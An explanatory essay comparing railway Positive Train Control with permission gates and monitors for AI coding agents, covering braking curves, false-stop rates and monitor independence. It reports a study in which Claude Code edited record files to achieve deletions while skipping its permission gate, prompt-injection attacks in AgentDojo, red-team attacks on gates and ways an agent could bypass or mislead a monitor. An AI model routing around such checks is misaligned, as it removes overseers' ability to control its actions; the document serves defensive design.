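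TPWS has trouble enforcing speed limits that require a train to slow down without stopping. Rail Engineer reports that several installations at such places did not work as required. Metro-North's system did not guard against this danger, and the British regulator now lists speeding among its most significant remaining signalling risks.

TPWS was also meant to be a stopgap. A public inquiry expected full protection to replace it within ten years, according to ORR's *Signalling system evolution and historical context*, but the regulator now expects to need it for many more years. Evans points out that TPWS weakened the safety case for a full system because it left few deaths for that system to prevent. An official who wants full protection could reasonably see this as a danger of starting small, while one with a limited budget could see it as a success.

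Britain also learned that full protection on part of a network can fail. Fatal collisions at Southall in 1997 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999 happened on a route with trial ATP equipment. The train's equipment was switched off at Southall, and the train that passed the red signal at Ladbroke Grove had none.

### Japan, Europe and Canada

Japan also began with a simple system after a disaster. In May 1962 a freight train passed a red signal at Mikawashima in Tokyo, setting off a series of collisions. The Failure Knowledge Database's *Multiple train collision at Mikawashima* gives the toll as 160 dead and 296 injured, many of them passengers who had climbed out of one train and were walking along the next track. The existing cab alarm warned drivers of a red signal but could not stop the train. Nakamura (2017), in *The risk of derailment and collision and safety systems to prevent*, says Japanese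 National Railways put automatic stops on all its lines in about four years. The new system stopped the train if the driver did not confirm the warning within five seconds.

Its narrow scope had consequences later. In 2005 a commuter train near Osaka took a curve too fast and derailed, killing 107 people, including the driver. The Congressional Research Service reports that an audit then found many other curves where the automatic brakes were set to trigger at too high a speed to prevent a derailment. From July 2006 the government required automatic stops that also enforced speed limits. According to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Railway Traffic Accident Trends*, the railways completed this work in June 2016. The addition took about ten years, much longer than the original system.

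The European Train Control System (ETCS) is more ambitious, since it supervises trains continuously and should eventually replace about 30 incompatible national systems. European law first required it on high-speed lines in 1996. By the end of 2024, it covered only about 10% of the main European network and 19% of the trains, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Third ERTMS Work Plan* (2026). The most important lines are supposed to have it by 2030, but Railway Pro's *Trackside ERTMS deployment* reports that national plans would cover only 51% of them by then.

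Much of this delay has causes unrelated to the number of dangers ETCS covers. The European Court of Auditors' *A single European rail traffic management system* (2017) found that officials had launched the programme without an overall cost estimate and that many companies saw no business case for their own investment. Most countries the auditors visited were adding ETCS to their national signalling and had no date for removing the old equipment. The old systems also often protected trains reasonably well. Evans cites figures for 2009 showing automatic protection on 90% of German track and 99% of Dutch track. Delaying ETCS in Germany therefore mainly delayed easier travel across borders, while American railroads that put off PTC often had no other system to stop their trains.

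Canada still had no equivalent requirement in 2026. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada describes PTC as specific to the United States. In 2013, the board asked the government to require automatic controls on major railways, after a passenger train took a 15 mph crossover at Burlington, Ontario, at 67 mph and three crew members died. Canada's two largest railways have had the technology for years, because they had to install PTC on their American main lines.

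### Did the full list of dangers delay PTC?

| System | What it enforces | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's first automatic stops | Response to a red-signal warning | All national railway lines in about 4 years |
| TPWS in Britain | Red signals and speed at selected places | All required places in about 4.5 years |
| PTC in the United States | All four dangers in the 2008 law | All required lines in 12 years |
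| ETCS in Europe | Continuous speed and movement limits | About 10% of the main network 28 years after the first requirement |

The table seems to show that broad systems take longer to build than narrow ones, which is probably part of why PTC took so long. Stopping a train at a red signal requires equipment at the signal and on the train. Enforcing every temporary speed limit and work zone also requires a track database, links to the dispatching office and a way to keep all of it up to date.

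But the systems differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the 12 years was due to the longer list. Japan had one national railway. Britain had recently broken up its own, but one company still owned nearly all the track, and every train already had a device that engineers could upgrade. American railroads had to equip a much larger network with many owners, mostly used by long freight trains. A system like TPWS also could not have prevented the chlorine accident at Graniteville, which happened in dark territory, where there are no signals to enforce.

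Automatic stops could probably have prevented the Chatsworth collision, where the engineer passed a red signal. Congress could have required automatic stops and speed enforcement on signalled passenger lines within four or five years and allowed longer for everything else. Some railroads would then have paid for equipment that PTC soon made redundant. The fixes at Metro-North and Philadelphia suggest that the extra cost would sometimes have been small, at least where a basic system was already in place.

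The length of the list explains much less about the 38 years before the mandate, when most lines were not required to have even a simple system. Canada did not adopt a narrower version in the meantime either. These cases suggest that scope matters less than a legal requirement in getting a project started, but matters more once work is under way.

### Limits that a program can check for an AI agent

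All four dangers in the PTC law involve a train going past a place or over a speed that someone has already defined. Some limits on AI agents are just as definite. An action gate can refuse any payment above $500, any command that deletes a backup, or any email to an address outside the company. An ordinary program can check these limits without another AI model and will give the same answer every time.

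Other harms have no such boundary. A program can count the recipients of an email but cannot easily determine whether the message reveals a customer's confidential information. It can detect that an agent changed the login code without determining whether the change created a security hole. A person or a model has to judge these cases, and models make mistakes.

Researchers have built general tools for enforcing definite limits. In AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), each rule has a trigger, conditions to check, and a response if they hold. A trigger might be an attempt to run a command, and responses include stopping the action and asking the user. The researchers tested their rules on coding agents, simulated household robots and self-driving software. The rules prevented more than 90% of the unsafe code runs and all the hazardous robot actions, and the checks took milliseconds.

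Writing good rules was harder than enforcing them. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the household robots, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules missed about 29% of the dangers. Even the better results come from tests where somebody had already listed the hazards. They show that a program can reliably enforce existing rules, but not that anyone will think of the right rules for a new job.

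Another system, Progent, by Shi, He, Wang and colleagues (2025), restricts which tools an agent can use and how it can use them. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as banking and email in which an attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads. It reduced the share of successful attacks from 41.2% to 2.2%. Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task requires. For example, if a user asks an agent to buy a laptop, an attacker might get the agent to choose one seller's laptop over a better one, and the purchase would look normal.

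Pro2Guard (2025), a follow-up to AgentSpec by the same team, addresses a different weakness, which is that a rule that examines one action at a time may respond only when harm is about to happen. Pro2Guard uses records of earlier runs to estimate how likely the current situation is to end badly, and intervenes when that probability passes a threshold. At its more cautious settings, it intervened early in up to 93.6% of the unsafe household tasks. This approach loosely resembles a braking curve, but the physics of a braking train is well understood, while Pro2Guard's estimates could be badly wrong in a situation unlike its earlier runs.

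The agents in these experiments are weaker than those of late 2026. A fixed limit still applies when the agent improves, since a gate can block a $600 payment no matter which model attempts it. But a more capable agent may find more ways to reach the same result without making the forbidden call.

### A first list for a company's coding agent

Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to its software and its cloud account. The company wants to start with a short list of actions that need a person's approval. The best candidates are actions that nobody can undo and that a program can recognise.

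| Action to hold for approval | What the gate checks | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting live data | Whether the call would remove a live database or the storage under it | A command that fills the database with wrong values |
| Deleting backups | Whether the call removes backups or shortens how long they last | Backups that stopped working weeks ago |
| Destroying encryption keys | Any request to delete a key | Overwriting the only copy of a key in an ordinary file |
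| Erasing the shared history of the code | Any forced change to the main copy | A harmful change that follows the normal process |
| Publishing private code or data | Whether the destination is outside the company | A password pasted into an approved outside service |

The PocketOS accident shows why the first entry covers storage as well as databases. A gate that checked only for database commands would have missed the call that deleted the storage volume, much as Metro-North's system did not cover the curve. The company should begin with the result it wants to prevent, as Congress did, and then look for every tool call that could cause it. It also needs accurate labels, because a program cannot protect live data labeled as a test copy.

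Simple limits can also fail when the agent acts repeatedly. A cap of $500 on each payment allows a hundred payments of $499, or $49,900 in total, so the gate also needs a limit on the daily total. Delayed actions are harder to catch. An agent could write a clean-up script that looks like any other file, and another program might run it that night, deleting the data without passing through the gate.

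The list can miss slow damage. If an agent introduces an error that gradually corrupts customer records, and the company keeps backups for 30 days, there may be no clean copy left if the error is discovered after three months. Each change would have looked routine and easy to reverse when the agent made it. The company would need to test the data itself to find the problem in time.

The list also does little to protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, because an agent can attack another firm without touching its own company's backups, keys or code. Limiting the agent to approved outside addresses would block some of these attacks, but many coding agents need the internet to download software and read documentation. The company would have to decide how much useful access to give up to protect others.

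## Setting the moment to intervene

Once a railroad has chosen the limits its system will enforce, it has to decide how long the system should wait for the engineer to act before applying the brakes. The system must brake early enough to keep the train within its limit, but braking too early stops trains whose engineers were about to brake anyway, and every unnecessary stop can delay the trains behind. The timing is hard to set for freight trains because nobody knows exactly how much distance a particular train will need to stop.

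### Why stopping distance is uncertain

A train that slows at a steady rate covers a distance equal to the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. It also covers some ground before the brakes take hold. If v is the speed, a the deceleration and t the delay while the brakes build up, then

stopping distance = v² / 2a + v × t

A freight train travelling at 50 mph (22.35 metres per second) needs about 1,670 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 0.15 metres per second every second. It needs about 2,080 metres with weaker brakes, at 0.12, and about 1,390 metres with stronger ones, at 0.18. These figures are illustrative and leave out the delay. A railroad could set the braking curve for the weakest brakes so that every train stopped in time, but the train with the strongest brakes would then stop about 700 metres early.

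Each second of delay adds another 22 metres to the stopping distance. The delay can be long on a freight train because the engineer applies the air brakes by lowering the pressure in a pipe that runs the length of the train. The pressure drop starts at the locomotive and takes time to reach the last car, so a longer train has a longer delay.

The computer therefore needs the train's length as well as its speed and weight, the slope and curvature of the track, and the condition of the brakes. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada also lists the locomotive's control settings. Mike Rush, of the railroads' industry association, told the Los Angeles Times that it also matters whether the train is hauling coal or something lighter, such as containers. Some of this is easy to supply, such as the slope, which is on the track map. But a freight train may have over a hundred cars, and the railroad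 may not know how well each car's brakes work.

*Development of an Operationally Efficient PTC Braking Enforcement Algorithm for Freight Trains* (Brosseau, Moore Ede and colleagues, 2013) describes how the computer predicts where a train will stop. It estimates the forces on the train at one moment, calculates from them the speed and position a moment later, and repeats this until the predicted speed reaches zero. Then it adds a safety margin to allow for error. If the predicted stopping point plus the margin lies beyond the limit, the computer applies the brakes.

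### How often the train must stop in time

An earlier pilot programme in Illinois required PTC to stop a train short of its limit 99.9995% of the time, which allows five failures in a million. Brosseau and colleagues, working for the federal regulator at a railroad research centre in Colorado, could find no statistical justification for that number. Such a strict target required a very large safety margin, so the computer sometimes warned engineers before they would normally start to brake, and it stopped some trains unnecessarily.

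The researchers estimated what different targets would achieve. In 2007 and 2008, trains on four large freight railroads exceeded their movement authority 820 times, or about once per million train-miles on signalled track. Twelve of those violations, six a year, led to accidents. With PTC, an accident would happen only if the engineer also missed the display in the cab and then the audible alarm, and the brakes stopped the train too late. The researchers put the chance of missing the display at 40% and of then missing the alarm at 20%.

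| Chance that PTC stops the train in time | Expected time between accidents |
|---|---|
| No PTC | 2 months |
| 95% | 42 years |
| 99.5% | 417 years |
| 99.95% | 4,167 years |
| 99.9995% | 416,667 years |

Brosseau and colleagues recommended 99.5%. The weakest part of their calculation is the figures for the display and the alarm, which come from an analysis of 27 accidents, and they accept that the true figures may be higher. But the recommendation does not depend much on these figures. Even if every engineer missed both the display and the alarm, a 99.5% system would go about 33 years between accidents of this kind.

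The longest intervals in the table are not believable as forecasts, because they assume PTC is always working and always has the right limits. A dispatcher's mistake or a failed radio would cause an accident long before 416,667 years. For the same reason, making the brakes almost perfect adds little safety once other failures are more likely. A train that overruns after PTC has braked it will also usually be moving slowly, which makes a serious collision less likely.

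Passenger trains have the same target, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Passenger Braking Algorithm Enhancement*.

### Stopping fewer trains too early

A lower target allows a smaller margin, but the railroads also needed better predictions. Brosseau and colleagues simulated each situation many times, randomly varying the train's properties within realistic ranges, and checked samples of the results on real trains. They counted a stop as excessively short if the train halted more than 500 feet before its limit from a speed below 30 mph, or more than 1,200 feet before it from a higher speed. The algorithm from the Illinois programme stopped the train excessively short in 75% of the simulations.

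The table shows how three newer versions performed. Wabtec is the company that supplies the onboard computer for the large freight railroads.

| Algorithm | Stopped before the limit | Stopped excessively short |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' final version | 98.91% | 8.24% |
| Wabtec's, with brake force calculated in the back office | 99.03% | 32.31% |
| Wabtec's, with assumed brake force | 99.66% | 40.27% |

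Only the most cautious version reached 99.5%, and it stopped two trains in five much too early. The researchers' version was far less disruptive but slightly missed the safety target. Some of its improvement over the Illinois algorithm therefore came from allowing more overruns, though such a small change could hardly explain most of the fall from 75% to 8%.

Much of the rest came from measuring each train's braking instead of assuming worst-case braking. The researchers added two adaptive functions, one that measures how long a pressure change takes to travel down the brake pipe and one that measures how strongly the brakes slow the train when the engineer uses them. The computer can then use a smaller margin if the train brakes well.

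*Freight Train Positive Train Control Braking Enforcement Algorithm Research and Testing* (Pate, Anaya and Brosseau, 2019) compared four ways of estimating brake force. Measuring it on board worked best and was the only method that accounted for changing conditions around the train. However, the computer can't measure the force until the crew has applied the air brakes while the train is moving. The other three methods estimate the force in the back office before the trip, which is less accurate but may be easier for railroads to adopt. Another study for the Federal Railroad Administration found the greatest improvement when the estimate used detailed records of every car.

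Using the emergency brake as a backup also allows a smaller margin, because the margin no longer has to cover the worst-case train on the network. Hard braking can strain the couplings between cars, but the analysis found no added risk from using the emergency brake this way.

The same backup helps with trains that have extra radio-controlled locomotives further back. These trains normally stop sooner because the brake signal starts from more than one place. Older algorithms did not account for this, partly because the radio link could fail just when it was needed. The researchers showed that an emergency application from the front alone would stop the train sooner than an ordinary application from both ends, so the computer could safely use the shorter stopping distance.

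The version of I-ETMS that Pate and colleagues tested met the 99.5% target in simulation. In daily use, however, railroads still reported too many warnings and some unwanted stops, both when trains had to slow down on steep slopes and when they approached a stopping point at low speed. Pate and colleagues wrote that tests and early operation had pointed to a significant effect on track capacity.

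### A fighter jet that waits longer

In 2014, the US Air Force began using a system with a much later trigger, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on the F-16 fighter. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's projected path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls it upright, pulls it into a climb and returns control to the pilot.

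The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing a crash third among their priorities, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore waits until a pilot who was aware of the danger would almost certainly have pulled up already. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including a student who lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona in 2016.

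Waiting that long works because an F-16 responds quickly and predictably. The last safe point to start braking one freight train could be hundreds of metres too late for another, so PTC needs a larger margin, even though its designers also want to avoid interrupting the engineer.

### The last moment to stop an AI agent

For an AI agent, the equivalent of stopping distance is the last point at which someone can prevent or undo an action. That point comes just before the agent sends an email or runs a command to delete a database that has no backups. It may come days after the agent edits a file, if the company keeps earlier versions and nobody has built anything on the new one.

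An action gate can stop even irreversible actions, but it makes the agent wait. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company limits the waiting. Commands that only read information skip the check. Edits to files inside the project also skip it, because a user can review and reverse them later.

That assumption can fail. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code on tasks such as deleting old stored files and cancelling jobs on a computer cluster. The project folder in these tests also held the records of which stored files and jobs existed. When the usual command was missing, the agent often edited those record files directly, which had the same effect but skipped the gate. The agent attempted more than a third of all its changes this way. A real project might keep such records elsewhere, but a company should check before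 treating every file edit as easy to reverse.

How much a parallel monitor can prevent depends on its speed. If it takes three seconds to evaluate a call and the agent makes one call per second, two or three more calls may run before the monitor can interrupt. This delay does little harm if the agent is editing files, but the interruption comes too late if the first call deleted the only copy of something. A company can use a gate for irreversible actions and a parallel monitor for the rest.

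#### Running the command before deciding

Unlike a railroad's control system, a software gate can sometimes run an action in a copy of the system and check the result before keeping or discarding it.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a gate called Caper that does this for commands an agent types into a command line. Caper saves the state of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A second AI model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason.

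This helps because the text of a command may reveal very little about its effects. A standard command to clear old build files could delete only temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, depending on a script it calls. The researchers made 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroyed a file, and paired each with a harmless version that used the same command. Without the record of effects, the model that approved commands blocked 62% of the harmless versions. With the record, it blocked 1% of them and stopped the harmful command in 84% of the dangerous tasks. Some form of harm still occurred in about 8% of the dangerous tasks.

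The model took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about the same as without the record. Running the command in the saved workspace added about half a second when the model approved it and 1.5 seconds when it did not.

Wu and colleagues also tested a system that lets the agent's command run, shows the agent what changed, and leaves it to reverse any damage. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 35% of the 102 still ended in harm. On a broader set of tasks, this system did slightly worse than having no approval step. The researchers point out that nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it. The two systems ran in different software, so the comparison is not exact, but relying on the agent to notice its own mistake is clearly a weaker safeguard.

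Caper can only reverse changes inside the saved workspace. At PocketOS, the destructive call went to an outside cloud provider. Caper's block on network traffic would have stopped the call during the trial run, but the trial could not have shown what the provider would delete, so the approving model would have had to judge the request from the attempted call.

#### When stopping halfway does harm

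A stationary train is nearly always safer than one running past its limit, so PTC's designers could make stopping the train the basic response everywhere. But stopping an AI agent can leave its work in a dangerous state.

An agent might be moving a million customer records to a new database, copying them in batches and deleting each batch from the old database once it is copied, when a monitor halts it after 400,000 records. If the company's website already reads from the new database, 600,000 customers will seem to have disappeared. If another program is still writing to the old database, the two sets of records will no longer match. Restarting from the beginning could create duplicates or overwrite newer information.

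For small changes, engineers can avoid this by using a transaction, which the database applies either completely or not at all. A large migration usually has to run in stages. The best time to block it is before the first batch, so the gate should check the whole plan, not just the next command. Once the work has begun, the monitor should normally let the current batch finish, then stop the job at a point where engineers can resume or reverse it. An immediate halt makes sense if the agent is destroying data, since every further batch would add to the loss.

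An action gate has the same problem, even though it acts before each call. Blocking the four-hundredth call leaves the migration as unfinished as interrupting the agent at that point would.

### How often the gates get it wrong

Anthropic's gate for Claude Code checks a tool call in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If this stage flags the call, the same model reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

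| | False stops | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through some of the harmful actions that the first stage caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the action as dangerous but then wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. The 17% figure is also imprecise because it represents about nine cases out of 52, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

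Anthropic later had the safety company Apollo Research attack the gate with artificial examples. After Anthropic gave the gate more information about the systems it was protecting, it missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic had seen some of those attacks while making the changes, but the gate also improved on a set that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic.

OpenAI's equivalent gate applies only when its coding agent, Codex, tries to act outside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox. The gate reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to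 ask the user.

The gate approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved, which suggests a false-stop rate of at most about 0.9%. Some of its refusals may have been correct, since users often approve requests without much thought. The gate missed 9.7% of artificial examples of an agent going too far.

Independent researchers have found much higher error rates. Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests that left some doubt about what the agent was allowed to act on, such as asking it to cancel "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions of three products on the same requests.

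| Test | Product | Missed violations | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, all changes | Claude Code | 81% | 20% |
| Ji and colleagues, only changes the gate checked | Claude Code | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues | Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

These rates are compatible with the companies' figures, because the requests deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while most calls in ordinary work are easy to judge. The second study has small samples, with only 24 forbidden actions for Claude Code, and each gate judged its own agent's actions, so the table is a poor guide to which product is safest. But people make vague requests, and the results suggest that gates are least reliable when the user has not said exactly what the agent may do.

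Yang and colleagues examined why the gates failed and found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, nothing available to the gate showed that the user meant only files belonging to one person. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and part of the software it covered, and reran the gates on the same actions. The share of the 143 forbidden actions that the gates missed fell from 67–92%, depending on the product, to 8–26%. False stops also fell, to 3% or less.

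A more capable model did not have this effect. For Codex and Qwen Code, a stronger model from the same company missed at least as many forbidden actions as the original. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked far more harmless actions.

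The added sentence serves the same purpose as a movement authority, since a PTC computer cannot enforce a limit that the dispatcher never sent. The result is partly a best case, because the researchers wrote the sentences from the same rules they used to grade the answers. A real user would have to think of the right restriction in advance. Agents that had the restriction mostly didn't need the gate, and none attempted a forbidden action when the researchers reran the tasks from the start.

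### A million actions a day

Harmful actions are rare, so even a gate with low error rates can stop far more safe actions than harmful ones. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the gate catches 90% of harmful actions but wrongly stops 0.5% of safe ones. Each day it will stop nine harmful actions and about 5,000 safe ones, so only about one stop in 550 is correct.

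Catching all ten harmful actions would barely change that ratio. To improve it much, the company has to reduce false stops, for example by checking in two stages. With the error rates Anthropic measured, the same million actions would give these results.

| | Safe actions stopped | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | about 85,000 | 9.3 |
| Both stages | about 4,000 | 8.3 |

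The second stage prevents about 81,000 false stops a day and lets roughly one more harmful action through. The slower check also has to run on only about 85,000 actions instead of a million. But 4,000 false stops remain, and a third check of the same material would probably help less, since the first two have already removed the easy mistakes. Giving the second stage new information may work better. Caper's record of effects and the users' added restrictions both reduced false stops without a more capable model, much as measuring a train's brakes allowed a smaller margin.

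Whether thousands of false stops matter depends on what each one costs. The first gate makes 5,000 false stops and nine true ones a day. If each false stop only makes the agent try again, using ten cents of computing, the company pays $500 a day, or about $56 for each harmful action prevented. If each one takes five minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour, the daily cost is $25,000, or about $2,800 for each harmful action prevented. Paying $2,800 would be reasonable to save a live database, but not to prevent a mistake that someone could fix in ten minutes.

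It also matters who has to deal with the stops. If 10,000 employees share the million actions and there are 4,000 false stops a day, each employee's agent hits one every two or three days, and the agent will often find another way to proceed without asking. A central security team that received all 4,000 would need about 67 person-hours a day to spend one minute on each.

Individual users are more likely to encounter a false stop in longer sessions. At a false-stop rate of 0.4% per call, the chance of at least one is about 10% in a session of 25 calls and 86% in a session of 500. An agent that did nothing wrong would reach Claude Code's limit of twenty blocks per session after about 5,000 calls on average. A company that wants its agents to work unattended for days therefore needs a lower false-stop rate than one whose agents finish in a few minutes, or a higher block limit, which also gives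 a misbehaving agent more attempts.

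## Keeping the monitor independent of what it watches

An override layer is useful only if it keeps working when the operator fails. That depends on four separate things: whether the layer has its own information about what the operator is doing, whether it does its own computation by a method that doesn't fail for the same reasons, whether it has its own power to act, and whether the operator can switch it off. A layer can do well on some of these and still protect nobody. For example, a passenger who sees a bus driver fall asleep has good information and sound judgement but no way to brake.

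### Stops that a button could satisfy

Many of the automatic stops that came before PTC let an engineer prevent the braking by pressing a button or moving a lever. When the train approached a signal that required it to slow down or stop, a warning sounded in the cab. The brakes came on only if the engineer did not acknowledge the warning within a few seconds. Japan's first automatic stops worked the same way.

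Such a system protects a train whose engineer has collapsed, but not one whose engineer acknowledges the warning and then fails to brake. On a busy line the warnings come so often that acknowledging them can become a habit. Users who approve 97% of a coding agent's requests may be forming a similar habit.

PTC checks how the train is moving, whether or not the engineer has responded. No button changes the braking curve, so the engineer can avoid a penalty brake only by slowing the train. Once the brake starts, the engineer cannot cancel it. The main exception is the work zone, where PTC still accepts a key press as proof that the train has permission to enter.

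### How independent PTC is

PTC gets the train's position and limits without the engineer's help. But the crew confirms the train's makeup and often enters its starting track, and PTC's data on whether a signal shows stop comes from the same signal system that the engineer obeys. If a fault makes that system treat an occupied track as clear, the engineer and the computer will both act on the mistake.

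PTC's computation is more clearly independent, because people and computers tend to fail for different reasons. A computer does not fall asleep or read text messages, and an engineer looking out of the window may notice a fallen tree that is not in the track database. But the railroads that use I-ETMS run the same onboard software, so one defect can weaken the protection on all of them. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Error and Malfunction* (2024) describes a defect in several versions of the software that could leave a speed restriction unenforced after a crew manually changed the train's direction of travel at or near a switch. Testers found it in a laboratory before it occurred on a working railroad, and the regulator considered the risk low.

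PTC can stop a train only by using the train's own brakes. In a 2022 safety advisory, the Federal Railroad Administration described a train that began to roll after standing for about three hours, because air had slowly leaked from its brakes. The conductor stopped it with the emergency brake before it reached a signal, beyond which another train was about to cross. PTC was working properly and would have applied the emergency brake when the train reached the signal. If the emergency brake had failed too, PTC could not have stopped the train.

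The connection to the brakes also gave crews a way to defeat PTC. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2021-01* (2021) warned that on some locomotives a crew member could prevent the system from braking. In May 2021, five months after the railroads finished installing PTC, one of the regulator's specialists watched an engineer do this during a test on a speeding freight train. In July the regulator ran its own tests on a freight train and a passenger train with different PTC systems, and got around both. It believed the problem mainly affected older locomotives with mechanical brake equipment. It recommended that railroads audit their fleets and report within ten days how many locomotives had the flaw.

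Until a railroad fixes such a locomotive, the protection is mostly legal. An engineer who disables PTC without permission can lose the certificate needed to drive trains. Crews sometimes have a good reason to switch PTC off, such as a malfunction. The federal regulations in eCFR's *PTC system use and failures* treat a system that a crew cuts out during a trip like a failed one, and let the train continue only under set conditions.

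### Adding to the old signals or replacing them

PTC depends on the signals mostly because it was built as an overlay. A standalone system would instead replace the existing signals or rules as the means of controlling trains. Europe's ETCS can work this way on lines with no trackside signals, where drivers follow a display in the cab.

Federal rules make an overlay easier to approve. An overlay that isn't designed to fail safely can still qualify if it removes at least 80% of the risk of the accidents PTC is meant to prevent. A standalone system must meet a higher standard because no older system remains as a backup. It also requires working equipment on every train on the line before the railroad can remove the old signals, whereas an overlay let American railroads equip their locomotives gradually. With a legal deadline approaching, nearly all of them chose the overlay, even though it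 meant maintaining two systems.

The overlay is also better for independence in one important way, because an engineer who can see the signals on a signalled line gets instructions that don't pass through the PTC computer. In a standalone system, the same equipment gives the engineer instructions and controls automatic braking, so one wrong movement authority can mislead the engineer and also keep the system from braking when it should.

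The Washington Metro had an accident of this kind in June 2009. Its trains normally drove themselves, and the automatic driving and automatic protection systems both relied on electrical circuits in the track to detect other trains. One circuit failed to detect a stopped train near Fort Totten station, so the driving system kept the next train moving and the protection system did not stop it. The operator's eyesight was the only independent source of information. The operator saw the stopped train and hit the emergency brake, but too late to prevent a collision that killed nine people.

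### A simple controller behind a complex one

Control engineers have a standard arrangement, called Simplex, for using a controller they do not fully trust. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s, partly so that operators could upgrade software in a running system without risking an accident.

A Simplex system has two controllers and logic that switches between them. One controller performs well but is too complex for anyone to prove safe. The other is simpler and performs less well, but its designers have verified it. Sha later gave the Boeing 777 as an example, because it backs up its sophisticated flight controls with simpler ones derived from the older 747.

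The switching logic requires the set of states, R, from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. At each check, the logic computes every state the system could reach under the complex controller before the next check. If any of those states lies outside R, the simple controller takes over; otherwise, the complex controller stays in control.

PTC has roughly this structure, with the engineer as the complex controller and the brakes as the simple one. A train's state is mainly its speed and its distance from the limit, and the train is inside R if it can stop within that distance.

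The freight train from the earlier example needs 1,670 metres to stop from 50 mph, ignoring the delay. It covers about 22 metres each second, so a computer that checks once a second has to brake with at least 1,692 metres left. With 2,000 metres left, the engineer can keep control. With 1,680 metres left, the train could still stop in time, but not if the computer waited until the next check to brake.

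Simplex works here because most of the danger depends on two numbers, and braking makes nearly every situation safer. A general-purpose AI agent has neither advantage. Its state includes every file, account and outside service it can affect, and nobody has a formula for which combinations are safe. The effects of its next step are also hard to bound, since one short command can start a program that makes thousands of changes. And no single action always restores safety, as the half-finished database migration showed.

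The complex controller must also be unable to alter the switching logic. An aircraft's flight software cannot rewrite its backup, but a coding agent's job is to change software, which may include the software that runs the monitor.

Simplex is more practical for an agent with a narrow job. In 2018 Google put an AI system in direct control of cooling in several data centres. The system had to stay within limits the operators set, and if the operators switched out of AI control, the cooling went back to ordinary rules. Caper, the gate that runs commands in a saved workspace, does something similar for coding. Restoring the saved workspace serves as its simple controller, which works as long as nothing has escaped the workspace.

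### Three monitors and the same four questions

The simplest monitor for an AI agent is a gate that applies fixed rules and runs on a computer the agent cannot change. Another is a second AI model that judges the agent's actions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another. The monitor can be a different model or a copy of the agent's own.

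| | Rule-based gate | Different model | Copy of the agent's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own information | Only if the company connects it to other records | Usually reads the agent's record of its work | Usually reads the agent's record of its work |
| Own computation | Yes | Partly | Very little |
| Own power to act | If every route to the action passes through it | Same condition | Same condition |
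| Safe from the agent | If the agent cannot change its rules or settings | Same condition, but the agent's text may mislead it | Same condition, and it may share the agent's aims |

However accurate a monitor is, it cannot stop an agent if it can only raise an alarm, so the company has to give it the power to block actions. Suppose a gate holds the only password for deleting a live database, so the agent must send its request through the gate. If the agent can get the same password somewhere else, it can bypass the gate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats blocking measures, such as sandboxes and reviews of proposed code changes, separately from monitoring that happens afterwards.

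Independent information is harder to provide. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a monitoring model may read the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. The reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. But the agent writes that reasoning, and a mistaken explanation could mislead the monitor as easily as it misled the agent. If the agent writes that a database is only a test copy, the monitor should check the company's inventory. That is closer to how PTC works, since PTC measures a train's speed without relying on the engineer.

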